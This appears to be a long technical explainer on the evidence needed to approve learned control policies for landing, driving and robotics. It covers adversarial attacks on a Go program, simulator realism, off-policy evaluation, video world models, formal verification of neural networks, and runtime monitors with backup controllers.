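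The attacker is weak enough at Go that amateurs can beat it. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring, a danger that KataGo doesn't detect until too late. Human experts have learned to use this strategy without a computer's help. Ordinary opponents presumably create such positions very rarely, so even millions of ordinary games might not have revealed the weakness.

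Wang and colleagues found the ring attack after fixing an earlier weakness. The first attacker had caused KataGo to end games too early, so they added a rule that prevented this and trained a new attacker against the repaired program.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. KataGo's developers had already added positions from the ring attack to its training, and the retrained program never lost to the original attacker. But when Tseng and colleagues trained that attacker further, using 8% as much computing power as the defence had used, its win rate rose to 92%. Its new strategy was a slight variation on the old one. Another attacker won 91% of games with an unrelated trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones.

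The second defence alternated between training an attacker and training the program to resist it, for nine rounds. The final program could beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker still won 42% of games when the program examined 65,536 positions per move. A newly trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence made attacks harder. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, and the resulting program lost 78% of games to a retrained attacker.

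The nine rounds also show that an unsuccessful search can be misleading. Three of the intermediate versions seemed fairly robust because the attackers trained against them did poorly, but the final attacker beat all three. Tseng and colleagues concluded that these versions were no more robust than the last version, and that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training.

A landing controller with a flaw like KataGo's might rarely meet the conditions that expose it, because no attacker is choosing the wind to exploit that flaw. Evaluators would need to estimate how often it would meet them. But the problem with retraining applies to any policy. If developers search for failures, train the policy on them and rerun the same tests, a perfect score may show only that the policy has learned those cases. The approver should ask for a new search against the retrained, frozen version, preferably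 by a team that didn't supply the training cases and has enough computing power to adapt its attacks.

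## Whether simulated and logged results hold in the real world

The failure rates in the previous section come from simulators, but the approver has to decide whether the policy is safe on a real runway or street. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulation and reality. If the simulator is easier than reality, a policy that would fail on the road can pass simulated tests and be wrongly approved. If the simulator produces failures that wouldn't happen in reality, the approver may reject a good policy, or engineers may spend months on faults that don't exist.

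### Where simulators differ from reality

A simulated camera may leave out glare, raindrops on the lens or worn lane markings. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that real and synthetic images that look alike can still produce different values inside a neural network, so making simulated images look right to a person isn't enough.

Contact is also hard to simulate. Touchdown, skidding on a wet road and a gripper closing on a soft object all depend on friction and deformation, which change with temperature, wear and dirt. The landing controller's simulated physics is therefore least reliable at touchdown, when all six safety conditions apply.

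Delays are easy to overlook. A real camera, computer and brake each take time to respond. At 30 miles per hour, an extra tenth of a second before braking adds 1.3 metres to the stopping distance, which can turn a near miss into a collision.

People also behave differently from their simulated versions. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes tests in which a self-driving car met a pedestrian, first in simulation and then on a track. In one collision, the car braked and then kept inching forward while the pedestrian hesitated. Five of eight track runs based on simulated failures were also unsafe. In another test, the car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian in simulation but came within 1.94 metres on the track. The simulator was useful for finding dangerous situations but predicted the safety margin poorly.

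A difference between test conditions and the real world matters to the approver only if it changes the policy's behaviour enough to change whether it passes. Few researchers have collected the measurements needed to check this. Only three of the 235 studies measured all four of sensor accuracy, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes.

### Replaying recorded drives

Recorded drives contain real images and real people. The simplest way to use one is to feed it to the policy and compare the policy's output at each moment with what the human driver did. In this open-loop test, unlike a closed-loop one, the policy's choices don't affect what it sees next.

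A recording shows only what happened after the human's actions. Suppose the human slowed down to let a van merge, and the policy would have kept its speed. The van's driver would probably have waited, but in the replay the van moves over anyway and the two vehicles collide. Testing on recordings can also hide failures. If the policy steers slightly too far left at every moment, an open-loop test puts the car back in the human's position each time, so it never leaves the road.

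Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published open-loop and closed-loop scores. Across seven driving systems, the distance between the planned path and the human's path barely predicted the closed-loop score. The rank correlation calculated from their table is −0.14, although they report −0.36. A correlation of −1 would mean that a smaller distance always went with a better closed-loop score. The system with the smallest distance had the second-worst closed-loop score.

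A newer open-loop score, from the NAVSIM benchmark, did much better. It simulates the next four seconds of the policy's plan and checks for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress, while other vehicles follow their recorded paths. Across eight systems, its rank correlation with the closed-loop score was 0.90. The collision part alone, which an approver would care about most, had a correlation of only 0.45. Some of the mismatch arises because the closed-loop score penalises slow driving. The system with the best collision record came fifth because it drove cautiously. The closed-loop tests were also simulated, so even a correlation of 1 wouldn't show that either score predicts crashes on real roads.

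*iPad* (2025) reports that, among versions of one driving policy, those with better collision scores in replay tended to drive worse in closed-loop tests. This may be because recorded drivers can't react to the policy.

Developers also train policies to raise these scores, which makes the scores less informative. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, built 42 pairs of short trajectories with similar scores for collisions, progress and comfort. One trajectory in each pair went the wrong way along its lane, for 8.8 metres on average. The original NAVSIM score differed by about 0.00002 between the two, on a scale from 0 to 1, because it does not include driving direction (a later version does). Two policies trained to raise the score scored higher but followed the direction of traffic less. In closed-loop tests, some gains from such training became losses when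 the researchers changed how the simulated car followed its planned path.

### Pairing real runs with simulated ones

A few real runs can show how wrong the simulator is. *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations* (2024) describes attempts to predict failures of a robot arm and a small racing car. Predictors based on simulation alone were 11% and 36% accurate. Adding a few real runs raised the accuracy to 89% and 100%.

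For an average, such as the share of safe landings, there is a simple statistical method. The tester makes n real runs and simulates each one under the same conditions. Let Fᵢ be the score of real run i and Gᵢ the score of its simulated twin. The tester also simulates k further runs, with scores G′ⱼ. The estimate of real performance is the simulated average plus the average real-minus-simulated difference:

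estimate = (1/k) × ΣG′ⱼ + (1/n) × Σ(Fᵢ − Gᵢ)

Suppose 40 of 50 real landings are safe. In simulation, 43 of the same 50 are safe, because the simulator doesn't reproduce three of the ten real failures. It therefore overstates the safe-landing rate by six percentage points (86% instead of 80%). If 88% of 10,000 further simulated landings are safe, subtracting those six points gives an estimated real rate of 82%.

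The correction works on average even if the simulator is bad, but a bad simulator makes the estimate imprecise. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, improve precision by multiplying every simulated score by a weight β, which they choose from the data. With the best β, the variance of the estimate is

(1/n) × (1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)) × Var(F)

where Var(F) is the variance of a single real score and ρ is the correlation between real and simulated scores across the pairs. Without a simulator, the variance would be Var(F)/n.

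In the landing example, ρ is about 0.8. When simulated runs are plentiful, k/(k + n) is close to 1 and the term in brackets is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. The 50 real runs are then worth 50/0.36, or about 139 runs. With 1,000 extra simulated runs they would be worth 128, and with 200, 102. More simulation cannot raise the figure above 139, because the size of the correction still depends on only 50 pairs.

The simpler formula, with β fixed at 1, can make the estimate less precise. If real and simulated scores vary equally, 50 real runs combined with simulation are worth 125 real runs alone at a correlation of 0.8, and exactly 50 at 0.5. Below 0.5, they are worth fewer than 50, so the tester would do better to ignore the simulator.

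The paired runs also have to be a random sample from the operating distribution. If a developer does them only on calm afternoons, when the simulator is accurate, the correction will be too small for landings in gusts.

### How much real testing this saves

Luo and colleagues tested their method on real driving and on a four-legged robot. For a car's closest distance to another vehicle at intersections, simulated and real values had a correlation of 0.995, and adding simulation to 138 real runs gave as good an estimate as 807 real runs alone. For the robot's speed errors, the correlation was 0.07, and adding simulation barely improved the estimate.

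They then used 50 of the robot's 200 pairs to train a function that predicts the real error from the simulated one, which raised the correlation to 0.62. They write that matching the result without simulation would have taken 38% more real tests. The variances in their table imply only about 6% more, because the 50 pairs used for training were no longer available for the estimate.

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) used the version with β fixed at 1. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photo. A robot arm then tried to pick up the real objects and put them on a plate or in a box, with partial credit for a successful grasp. They tested two policies, one that had learned from 200 demonstrations with a single toy tomato, and a general-purpose robot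 model called π₀ that they had trained further on seven objects.

| Policy and starting positions | Average real score | Correlation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 25% | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| π₀, four positions | 83% | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| π₀, three easier positions | 98% | −0.05 | None |

Each result used 60 pairs and hundreds or thousands of extra simulated runs. The variance formula would give a saving of nearly half for the tomato policy. Badithela and colleagues got a smaller saving, partly because they used stricter confidence intervals, which hold for any number of runs. They found that intervals based on Luo and colleagues' method could be too narrow, especially when simulated runs greatly outnumbered real ones. An approver should therefore prefer the smaller figure.

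### Why pairing helps little with rare failures

The last row of the table is most like an approval decision. The robot nearly always succeeded, so there was little variation for the simulator to predict. The real-minus-simulated differences varied about twice as much as the real scores, so adding simulated runs made the estimate less precise.

The problem gets worse with a safer policy. If a landing controller fails once in 1,000 landings, there is a 95% chance that 50 real landings will include no failure. If all 50 simulated twins are safe too, the average difference is zero and the method appears to confirm the simulator, but the pairs contain no evidence about whether the simulator can reproduce a real failure. By the exact bound used earlier for test runs, up to 5.8% of landings could still be safe in simulation and unsafe in reality. The 50 real landings alone give the same 5.8% bound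 on the failure probability, so adding a million simulated landings would not improve it.

About ten real failures would be enough for a rough check of the correlation, but collecting them would take around 10,000 real landings. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) also notes that methods for estimating averages are inefficient for finding rare failures. Its method uses simulated results and earlier real tests to choose the next real test. This is a better way to find failures when only a few real tests are possible, though it doesn't produce a failure rate by itself.

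### Reweighting logs from an older policy

If an older policy has already operated in the real world, its logs can provide evidence about a new one without a simulator. The old policy must have chosen its actions partly at random, with known probabilities. Suppose the old policy abandoned 10% of gusty approaches and the new one would abandon 50%. Each abandoned approach in the logs counts five times, and each continued one counts 0.5/0.9, or 0.56 times. Unlike a replay, this reweighting keeps the real consequences of the actions taken in every logged run.

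This is importance sampling again, with the policy's choices in place of gusts. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, multiply the score of each logged run by

∏ₜ π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

where aₜ is the action the old policy took in state sₜ. They then average the weighted scores.

The weights can become very large over long sequences because each is a product with one factor per decision. Suppose the old policy takes the new policy's preferred action 90% of the time, and the new policy always takes it. Over 20 steps, 12% of the logged runs match the new policy throughout, and each gets a weight of about 8. A one-minute landing with ten decisions a second has 600 steps, so fewer than one run in 10²⁷ would match, and all the others would get a weight of zero. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy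 Evaluation* (2017) notes that the variance can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. One common remedy weights each reward using only the decisions made up to that point, but Liu, Bacon and Brunskill showed in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) that this doesn't always reduce the variance.

Thomas and colleagues contributed a usable lower bound on the new policy's average score. They cap each weighted score at a threshold they choose using a twentieth of the data. Since no score is negative, a cap can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true average.

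Thomas and colleagues tested their method on 100,000 simulated runs, each 20 steps long, of a car that has to climb out of a valley. The average weighted score was 0.191. The largest observed was 316, but the largest possible was about 2.5 billion. A standard method, whose bound depends on the largest possible score, gave a 95% lower bound of −5,831,000 for a score that can't be negative. Their method gave a lower bound of 0.154.

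That is a big improvement, but the bound is still about a fifth below the estimate after 100,000 very short runs. An approver would need far more precision to tell a 99.9% success rate from 99.99%. The method is also unsuitable for logs from the repeatable policies that aviation rules favour, because a policy that always takes the same action in the same state leaves no record of what other actions would have led to.

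### Learned video simulators

In 2025 and 2026, researchers increasingly replaced hand-built simulators with video models. They train each model on recordings to predict the next camera images from the current ones and the machine's next action. The policy picks an action based on the generated images, the model generates the images that follow, and the cycle repeats. A person or another model then judges from the video whether the policy succeeded.

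*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) compares a simulator based on the video model Veo with more than 1,600 real trials of a two-armed robot. On five tasks, the simulator ranked eight versions of the robot's policy accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low. The simulated runs lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere. The simulator still revealed some real dangers. In one simulated scene, the robot touched a person's hand after being told to grab a block quickly, and the team reproduced this in the real world with props.

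Other video models overestimate success, which is the more dangerous error. Both models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks look easier than they were, though the comparison used only five real runs per task and policy. *ProWorld* (2026) describes one cause, in which the robot misses an object but the video shows a successful lift. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that such false successes were most common where policies usually failed. Its training method cut the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a physics simulator rather than real robots. The remaining error is still larger than the 5% failure rate that Jiang and Yang allowed.

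Researchers usually report the correlation between predicted and real success rates across policies. *ProWorld* reports 0.95 for three policies on four tasks. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies, but its model received the recorded actions from each real run, so the policies never had to react to the model's images.

A high correlation of this kind helps in choosing between policies, but it can hide a large error in the predicted failure rates. If three policies really fail in 1%, 2% and 5% of runs, and the simulator predicts 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.5%, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though every prediction is ten times too low. This correlation also differs from the ρ in the variance formula, which measures how well the simulator predicts the outcomes of individual runs. A video model could get every policy's average right without being able to predict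 which runs would fail.

Simulators can even rank policies in the wrong order. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reports that some models misranked two robot policies when they generated images in two steps instead of ten. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits an error in the simulator.

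The same survey covers driving. GAIA-3 is a driving video model whose developers list policy evaluation among its uses. OmniDreams generates only the sensor data, while a conventional simulator called AlpaSim handles traffic and physics. That division should prevent some physical impossibilities, but the policy may still act on sensor data with an invented or missing pedestrian. Luo and colleagues' driving simulator also used learned reconstructions of real scenes. Its correlation of 0.995 is high, but it applies to the distance between vehicles in logged traffic. Luo and colleagues did not test whether the simulator predicts crashes.

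### Assessing a simulator's credibility

Regulators have started to ask for evidence about the simulator as well as the policy. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* calls for criteria to assess results from "virtual toolchains", the linked models and programs that make up a simulation. The new UN rules on automated driving include a "Testing Credibility Framework", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

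A credibility assessment broadly requires the developer to explain what the simulator is for, where its data came from and what it leaves out. The developer also has to show that the software solves its equations correctly, that its results match physical tests, and how much uncertainty remains. The physical tests need to cover the conditions in which the approver will rely on the simulator, because a simulator that matches real landings in calm air may still model gusts incorrectly.

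*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) compares five assessment frameworks and finds that they depend heavily on what developers report about themselves, with few ways to check it independently. The frameworks also assess models one at a time. A good tyre model and a good camera model can still give wrong results together, for example if the simulated delay between them is inaccurate.

An approver can reduce both problems by choosing the physical tests after the developer has frozen the whole simulator, and by collecting the simulator's predictions before anyone runs the tests. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend reporting tests that pass in simulation but fail in reality separately from those that fail in simulation but pass in reality. In the example of 50 paired landings, the simulator's predictions were right 94% of the time, but it predicted that three of the ten unsafe landings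 would be safe. If the developer then adjusts the simulator until it reproduces those three, the approver needs new landings to find out whether it has improved.

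## Proving properties of a policy in closed loop

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many situations at once, whereas test runs, real or simulated, only show what a policy did in the situations somebody tried. Such a proof usually establishes that a system starting from any state in a given set never enters an unsafe state. The proof is about a mathematical model of the machine and its surroundings, so an approver has to judge the model as well as the proof.

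### What a proof claims

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, describe a system by a rule for its next state:

next x = x + (F(x) + B × u(x) + ε) × δ

Here x is the current state, u(x) is the network's output, F(x) is how the state would change without control, B describes the effect of the controls, ε is a disturbance such as a gust, and δ is the length of a time step. The developer states the possible starting states, the allowed disturbances and the set A of unsafe states. Let Xₜ be the set of all states the system could be in after t steps. The system stays out of danger for T steps if

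Xₜ ∩ A = ∅ for every t from 0 to T

which means that no reachable state is unsafe. Akinwande and colleagues also require every run to reach a goal, which rules out a landing controller that stays safe by never landing.

The proof covers every sequence of allowed disturbances, including the worst, so it doesn't depend on their probabilities. If the proof and the model are both correct, the failure probability for this hazard is zero under any operating distribution that stays within the stated sets.

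A made-up example illustrates the methods below. An aircraft taxis along a centreline, and x is its distance to the right of the line in metres. Each second, the policy steers back half of that distance and a gust moves the aircraft by w metres, up to 1 metre either way, so the next x is 0.5x + w. The aircraft starts within 2 metres of the line and would leave the taxiway 5 metres from it.

### Checking the network by itself

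Early work analyzed only how a network's outputs depend on its inputs, without modeling the physical system it controls. Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, which add up weighted inputs and output the total if it is positive (the unit is "on") and 0 if it isn't ("off"). Once you know which units are on, the network reduces to a linear formula, and standard methods can settle questions about it. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations of on and off, which is too many to check one by one.

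*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids trying most combinations of active and inactive units. For example, suppose a network computes max(0, x) in one unit and max(0, −x) in another, then adds the two. We want to know whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output of at least 0.5. Reluplex starts with every value at 0, which violates the output requirement. It raises the output to 0.5, then the first unit's output to 0.5 so that the sum is right, then that unit's input, and finally x. The second unit now has an input of −0.5 and correctly outputs 0, so every constraint holds and x = 0.5 is an answer.

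To prove a property, the user has Reluplex search for an input that would violate it. Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, one with a unit on and one with it off, only after repairing that unit five times. If every case ends in a contradiction, no such input exists.

Katz and colleagues applied Reluplex to a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's developers had stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes and were exploring replacing the table with 45 small networks that total under 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and receives the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, along with the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Reluplex proved, for example, that one network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft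 is near and approaching from the left, within specified input ranges.

Earlier specialised tools could handle only networks with 10 to 20 hidden units. Reluplex could handle the larger ACAS Xu networks, but it took about 110 hours to prove one property for 41 of them and ran out of time on the other four. Tools are now much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The property held in 139 cases and failed in 47.

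All of these properties concern a single decision. A network that advises a right turn now could advise a left turn a second later, and the aircraft might still collide. A closed-loop proof has to include how the aircraft moves between decisions.

### Following a set of states through time

Reachability analysis starts with a box that contains every initial state. A tool calculates the range of outputs the network could produce anywhere in the box, then combines that range with the physics and the disturbances to get a new box that contains every possible next state. If the new box doesn't touch the unsafe set, the tool repeats the calculation for the next step.

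The boxes usually include states that the system can't reach. In the taxiing example, x starts between −2 and 2, and the steering and the gust are each between −1 and 1. Adding these ranges puts x between −4 and 4 after one second. The steering range then widens to between −2 and 2, which puts x between −7 and 7 after two seconds. The boxes are too large because adding the ranges allows an aircraft on the right to steer further right. The second box extends beyond the edge of the taxiway, so the result is inconclusive, even though the aircraft never gets more than 2 metres from the line.

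One remedy is to keep the formula that connects the steering to the position. The tool then calculates with next x = 0.5x + w, and the range stays at −2 to 2 for any number of steps. The other remedy is to cut the box into pieces. With 40 pieces, each 0.1 metres wide, even the crude calculation gives −2.05 to 2.05 after one second. But a system with six state variables, each cut into 40 pieces, would need about 4 billion boxes.

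CLIPPER, a tool by Akinwande and colleagues, combines the two remedies. It carries linear bounds through the network and the physics over many time steps, and splits only where it estimates that a split will tighten the result most. It can split the range of a state variable, at the start or at a later step, or split a network unit into its on and off cases.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate avoids following the states step by step, and the resulting proof has no time limit. It is a function B(x) that meets three conditions:

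1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state.
2. B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
3. If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(next x) ≤ 0 for every allowed disturbance.

The system therefore starts where B is zero or negative and can never leave that region, and all the unsafe states lie outside it.

For the taxiing aircraft, try B(x) = x² − c², which is zero or negative within c metres of the centreline. The first condition requires c to be at least 2, and the second requires it to be less than 5. From within c metres, the furthest the aircraft can be a second later is 0.5c + 1, so the third condition requires

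0.5c + 1 ≤ c

which again means that c is at least 2. Choosing c = 3 gives the certificate B(x) = x² − 9. An aircraft that is 3 metres out will be at most 2.5 metres out a second later.

A trained network wouldn't steer back exactly half the distance. Suppose a solver proves that, within 3 metres of the line, the network's steering is always within 0.3 metres of that value. The furthest next position is then 1.5 + 0.3 + 1 = 2.8 metres, and the certificate still works. The competition that Ladner and colleagues describe includes a similar test of whether an aircraft taxiing controller's output stays within a band around simple linear formulas. Nine tools settled all 60 cases, and the output stayed within the band in 59.

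For harder problems, developers often train a second neural network to act as B, then use a solver to check it at every state. The competition had 12 such problems, from control tasks with two to six state variables. Three tools settled them all, proving six certificates correct and six incorrect. An incorrect certificate doesn't mean the policy is unsafe, because a different B might prove it safe.

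### Proving something about a simpler copy

Another approach is to replace the network with something easier to analyse. In 2018, Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama introduced VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate a network. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is the altitude below ten metres?", that ends in an action.

VIPER first runs the network and trains a decision tree on its actions. It then runs the tree, labels each state the tree reaches with the action the network would take there, and adds these examples to the training data. This trains the tree to recover from its mistakes, which ordinary imitation does poorly. VIPER also gives more weight to states where a wrong action would greatly reduce future reward, according to the network's estimates. After several rounds, it keeps the tree that performs best.

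When the policy is a decision tree, each path through the tree assigns a single action to a simple region of states, so a solver can combine the tree with the physics fairly easily. Bastani and colleagues proved that one tree never loses a toy version of the video game Pong, and that another keeps a pole balanced on a cart.

The proof covers only the tree. Even if the tree agrees with the network in 99.9% of states, the network could still crash the aircraft in the other 0.1%. The developer therefore has to deploy the tree to benefit from the proof, which may mean accepting worse performance. The method also suits short lists of measurements much better than camera images, because the brightness of one pixel gives very little information.

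### What the tools can handle in 2026

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on 12 closed-loop problems. The networks have at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers. The table shows some of the problems.

| Task | State variables | Time covered | Decisions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps its distance when the car ahead brakes | 6 | 5 s | 50 | All four tools proved it |
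| Small drone reaches and holds an altitude | 12 | 5 s | 50 | Two tools proved it, in 33 seconds and 58 minutes |
| Cart on a spring stays within limits | 4 | 20 s | 20 | Three tools proved it |
| Cart balances a pole | 4 | 10 s | 500 | One tool proved it, for a smaller set of starting states |
| Spacecraft keeps to a speed limit while docking | 4 | 40 s | 40 | No tool proved it |

Jiang and Yang's landing controller has six state variables, which is within this range. But the one-minute landing described earlier requires 600 decisions, and touchdown adds contact forces.

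CLIPPER proved six of the eight requirements that hold in its version of these problems, but failed on the drone and the docking spacecraft. The five tools that Akinwande and colleagues compared it with proved none of the requirements it missed.

A failed proof is weak evidence that a policy is unsafe. Simulations suggest that the docking controller is safe, but one tool proved it safe for only half the range of starting speeds. An approver who insisted on a full proof might reject a safe controller. Developers can reduce this risk by training policies to be easier to verify. For a robot that has to avoid an obstacle, one tool needed 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller, but only 2.3 seconds to verify one trained using whole sets of states instead of single points.

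The tools can analyse much larger networks when they leave out the physics. In Ladner and colleagues' competition, the best tool settled 80% of 200 problems about image classifiers with around 20 layers. For each problem, the tool had to determine whether tiny changes to one photo's pixels could change its label, so a proof applies only to that photo.

None of the 12 closed-loop problems uses a camera. The taxiing controller in Ladner and colleagues' competition takes images, but the problem replaces the camera with a surrogate, a second network that generates a picture from the aircraft's position, heading and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. The tools check single decisions, not a whole taxi run. In 2025, Cai, Fan and Bak published a closed-loop method for image-based controllers that also relies on a surrogate.

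### How a correct proof can mislead

The physics model may be wrong. If gusts could push the taxiing aircraft 3 metres instead of 1, three in a row would move it from the centreline to 3, 4.5 and then 5.25 metres away, which is off the taxiway. The proof would still be correct, but only for gusts that push the aircraft at most 1 metre.

Smaller modelling choices can also reverse a result. In one of Sasaki and colleagues' problems, a controller has half a second to bring a tilted pendulum within 1 radian of upright. Three tools proved that it succeeds if it updates its command every twentieth of a second. In a fourth tool, which models the controller as responding continuously, it fails. Akinwande and colleagues also found that it fails when they approximated the pendulum's motion by a series of straight-line jumps. All three results may be correct because each is about a different model,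 but only one of the models can match the machine the approver is considering.

The model also includes the people who act on the policy's output. VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu, tells a pilot to climb or descend. For an aircraft that starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second, the tools proved the safety property assuming the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, but the property fails if the pilot always chooses the worst one. The written specification requires safety for every permitted choice, so the proof doesn't show that the system meets it.

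Sometimes the model of the physics is a neural network. In one set of competition problems, a small network trained to approximate a drone's motion replaces the equations, so the tools don't have to handle trigonometric functions. Someone then has to show how far the network's approximation can be from the real drone's motion. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists correct and useful models of the environment as an open problem in verifying learned systems.

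Most closed-loop proofs also assume perfect perception. If the taxiing policy estimates the aircraft's position from a camera, and the estimate is off by up to e metres, the steering is wrong by up to 0.5e. The third condition becomes 0.5c + 0.5e + 1 ≤ c, or c ≥ e + 2. Since c has to be less than 5, the proof works for any error below 3 metres. But nobody can write down every image a camera might produce in rain or glare, so the evidence that the error stays below 3 metres has to come from testing. A proof that uses an image generator still needs this testing, because it covers only the images the generator can produce.

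Another gap lies between the quantities in the physical problem and the numbers the network uses. According to slides from the Topos Institute (2025), connecting the two requires a separate "embedding proof", alongside proofs about the environment and the network. In one of Sasaki and colleagues' problems, the real command is the network's output minus 10. If the flight software left out that subtraction, the proof would apply to a different controller from the one in the aircraft.

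Proofs also usually treat numbers as exact, but a chip rounds them, and two chips can round differently. Rounding matters most when the safety margin is tiny. The taxiing certificate has half a metre to spare, far more than any plausible rounding error. Compressing a network to fit a flight computer changes it much more than rounding does, so the proof has to use the compressed version.

The verification tool can also be wrong. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic in Reluplex for speed, and acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee correct results. In the 2026 competition, the fourth-placed tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one such answer and settled 3,164 problems. The runner-up, whose developers had an AI model write the code, had no recorded errors. An approver can ask for results from two independent tools, or for a proof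 that a small separate program can check. The competition's organisers want to require such proofs eventually.

Finally, the specification may omit the hazard. VerticalCAS is supposed to prevent near collisions, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The property in Sasaki and colleagues' report requires more than 100 feet of vertical separation for the first ten seconds. But the aircraft begin 25 seconds away from losing their horizontal separation, so the property stops applying 15 seconds before a collision could happen. A system could satisfy the property and still let the aircraft collide, or violate it safely by passing through the other aircraft's altitude while still far away. This is acceptable in a benchmark for comparing tools, but it would be a serious mistake in an application for approval.

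A specification can also be too strict. One ACAS Xu property requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks. Katz and colleagues report that the violations were later judged acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. That may be right, but an approver should want someone other than the developer to make that judgement.

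### Why verifiers still want proofs

Katz and colleagues note that earlier certification work on the collision avoidance system used 1.5 million simulated encounters, and argue that such testing can't show that a network has no faults. Even if all the encounters were random and none had failed, the failure rate could still be as high as about two per million by the rule of three. A fault confined to a small region of states could easily remain hidden. A proof covers every state in the region being checked, so it rules out such a fault there, however rarely the aircraft would encounter it. When the property is false, the solver can often return an exact input that violates it, which gives engineers something to fix.

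Verifiers also reply that a proof makes its assumptions explicit. A simulator relies on models of the physics and the pilot too, but their assumptions may be hard to find in thousands of lines of code. In the taxiing proof, one stated assumption is that gusts push the aircraft at most 1 metre, and anyone who knows the airport can dispute that figure. This is a good reason to prefer a proof to simulated runs of the same model, but a proof doesn't replace real test runs, which can reveal that the model is wrong.

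An approver can combine a proof with estimates of how often its assumptions fail:

failure probability ≤ chance that an assumption fails + chance of a failure the specification doesn't cover

If gusts exceed the 1-metre limit on one taxi run in 10,000, the proof alone can't establish a failure probability below one in 10,000. The developer may be able to establish a lower probability by proving safety under stronger gusts. With perfect steering and sensing, the same certificate method works for any gust limit below 2.5 metres, and gusts that strong might occur only once in a million runs.

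Estimating how often gusts exceed 2.5 metres is also easier than estimating how often the policy fails. Airports have decades of wind records, and those records stay valid when the developer changes the software. The proof applies to only one frozen version, but rerunning it on an update may take minutes, whereas a robotaxi fleet would need months of driving to rebuild its record on fatal crashes. A runtime monitor can even check some assumptions during operation and stop the aircraft when the wind is too strong.

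## Approving a policy together with a monitor and a backup controller

An approver who can't show that a learned policy is safe may still be able to approve a system that contains it. The usual design is the Simplex architecture, in which the learned policy normally controls the machine while a runtime monitor checks every step. When danger is near, the monitor passes control to a backup controller simple enough for engineers to analyse thoroughly. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed the architecture for trying out new controllers on safety-critical machines, and the backup often does little more than stop the machine.

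The untrusted controller can also be a person. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a student F-16 pilot who passed out during a turn over Arizona in 2016. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected that the jet was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the desert.

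A backup can be very simple. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, protected a neural network that balances a pendulum with a single formula:

command = −12.05 × angle − 5.87 × angular speed

The formula provably keeps the pendulum upright from any state in a certain region. The network may take any action that keeps the pendulum in that region, and the formula takes over if an action would move it out. The developer can therefore keep using the network, which wasn't possible with the decision trees in the previous section. In simulation, the formula never had to take over.

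### One control step

Finding such a region in advance can take too much computation for a machine with many state variables. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) instead proposes checking one state at a time while the machine is running. The monitor allows an action only if the backup controller could still recover afterwards.

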